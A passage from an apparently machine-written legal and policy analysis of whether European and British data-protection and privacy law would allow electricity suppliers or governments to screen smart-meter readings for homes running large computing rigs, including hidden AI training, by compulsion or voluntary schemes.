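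| Other companies | Consent | Refuse or withdraw |

Residents can usually refuse a smart meter, although some tariffs require one. Opting out of half-hourly readings would help hide a single computer, but not a large miner.

None of these permissions clearly covers a search for computing. A supplier that has half-hourly data for settlement cannot simply use it to look for miners, and a network operator's combined data may show that a street is overloaded without showing which home is responsible. Suppliers have a licence duty to detect and investigate theft, which supports examining a home where someone has tampered with the meter but is a weaker reason to screen every paying customer.

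Police can ask a supplier for one home's readings. Data-protection law lets the supplier disclose them if refusing would hinder an investigation, but does not require it to. To compel disclosure of confidential business records, police normally need a judge's order, which requires reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed a serious enough offence. Stealing electricity can be serious enough, but owning a powerful computer is not an offence.

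### A law that orders suppliers to report steady loads

If a country required suppliers to report every home that drew more than 2 kW in nearly every hour for two weeks, that law would supply a legal basis for the reporting. It could also allow suppliers to use readings they had collected for another purpose, and authorise access to the meter, which the ePrivacy Directive would otherwise restrict. In France, the law would also have to order the collection of detailed readings from households that had never agreed to it.

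Screening every home without suspicion would be the hardest step to defend legally. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law that interferes with privacy must be necessary and proportionate. Earlier estimates for such a test ranged from 100 to about 13,000 wrongly flagged homes per million, so a government could not yet show that most reports would be correct. It would also have to explain why it could not track chip sales or measure transformers instead.

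Court rulings on phone records raise the same difficulty. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice allowed automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only when a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. The analysis also had to be temporary and open to independent review. Meter readings are less revealing, so a court might be more lenient. In the Latvian tax case, the Court of Justice accepted that an authority could demand data on many people if the purpose was specific and the data necessary. A government that wanted to find hidden AI training would probably still have to produce evidence that such training was happening in homes.

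The law would be easier to defend if it covered only overloaded transformers, had suppliers contact the customer first, and required inspectors to check a flag before anyone recorded an offence. British courts could not strike down an Act of Parliament that ordered the wider search, but they could declare it incompatible with the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

### A voluntary scheme

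A supplier could instead ask customers for permission to run the same test, perhaps in return for a free wiring check. Consent would provide the legal basis and permit access to the meter. The request would have to be separate from the electricity contract, describe the test and name everyone who would receive the result.

The weakest step in relying on consent is proving that residents agreed freely. If refusing raised their bills or put them on a list for inspection, their consent would probably be invalid. A scheme run by the agency that issues the fines would have the same problem, because people may feel unable to refuse an authority. The account holder also cannot consent for a lodger who owns the computer. Using the result only for a safety check would reduce these problems, but the supplier would then need another legal basis to pass it to investigators.

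Such a scheme would find few people who wanted to hide a rig. Suppose 30% of ordinary households joined, but only 3% of the 1,000 homes with a rig did. With 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the supplier would find 27 rigs and wrongly flag 2,997 homes, a precision of 0.9%.

Volunteers would be more useful for testing the detector. Inspectors could confirm that a few thousand of their homes had no rig, which is the number needed to measure a very low false-positive rate. A government would need evidence like that to defend a compulsory search, and could collect it lawfully by searching only the homes of people who had agreed.
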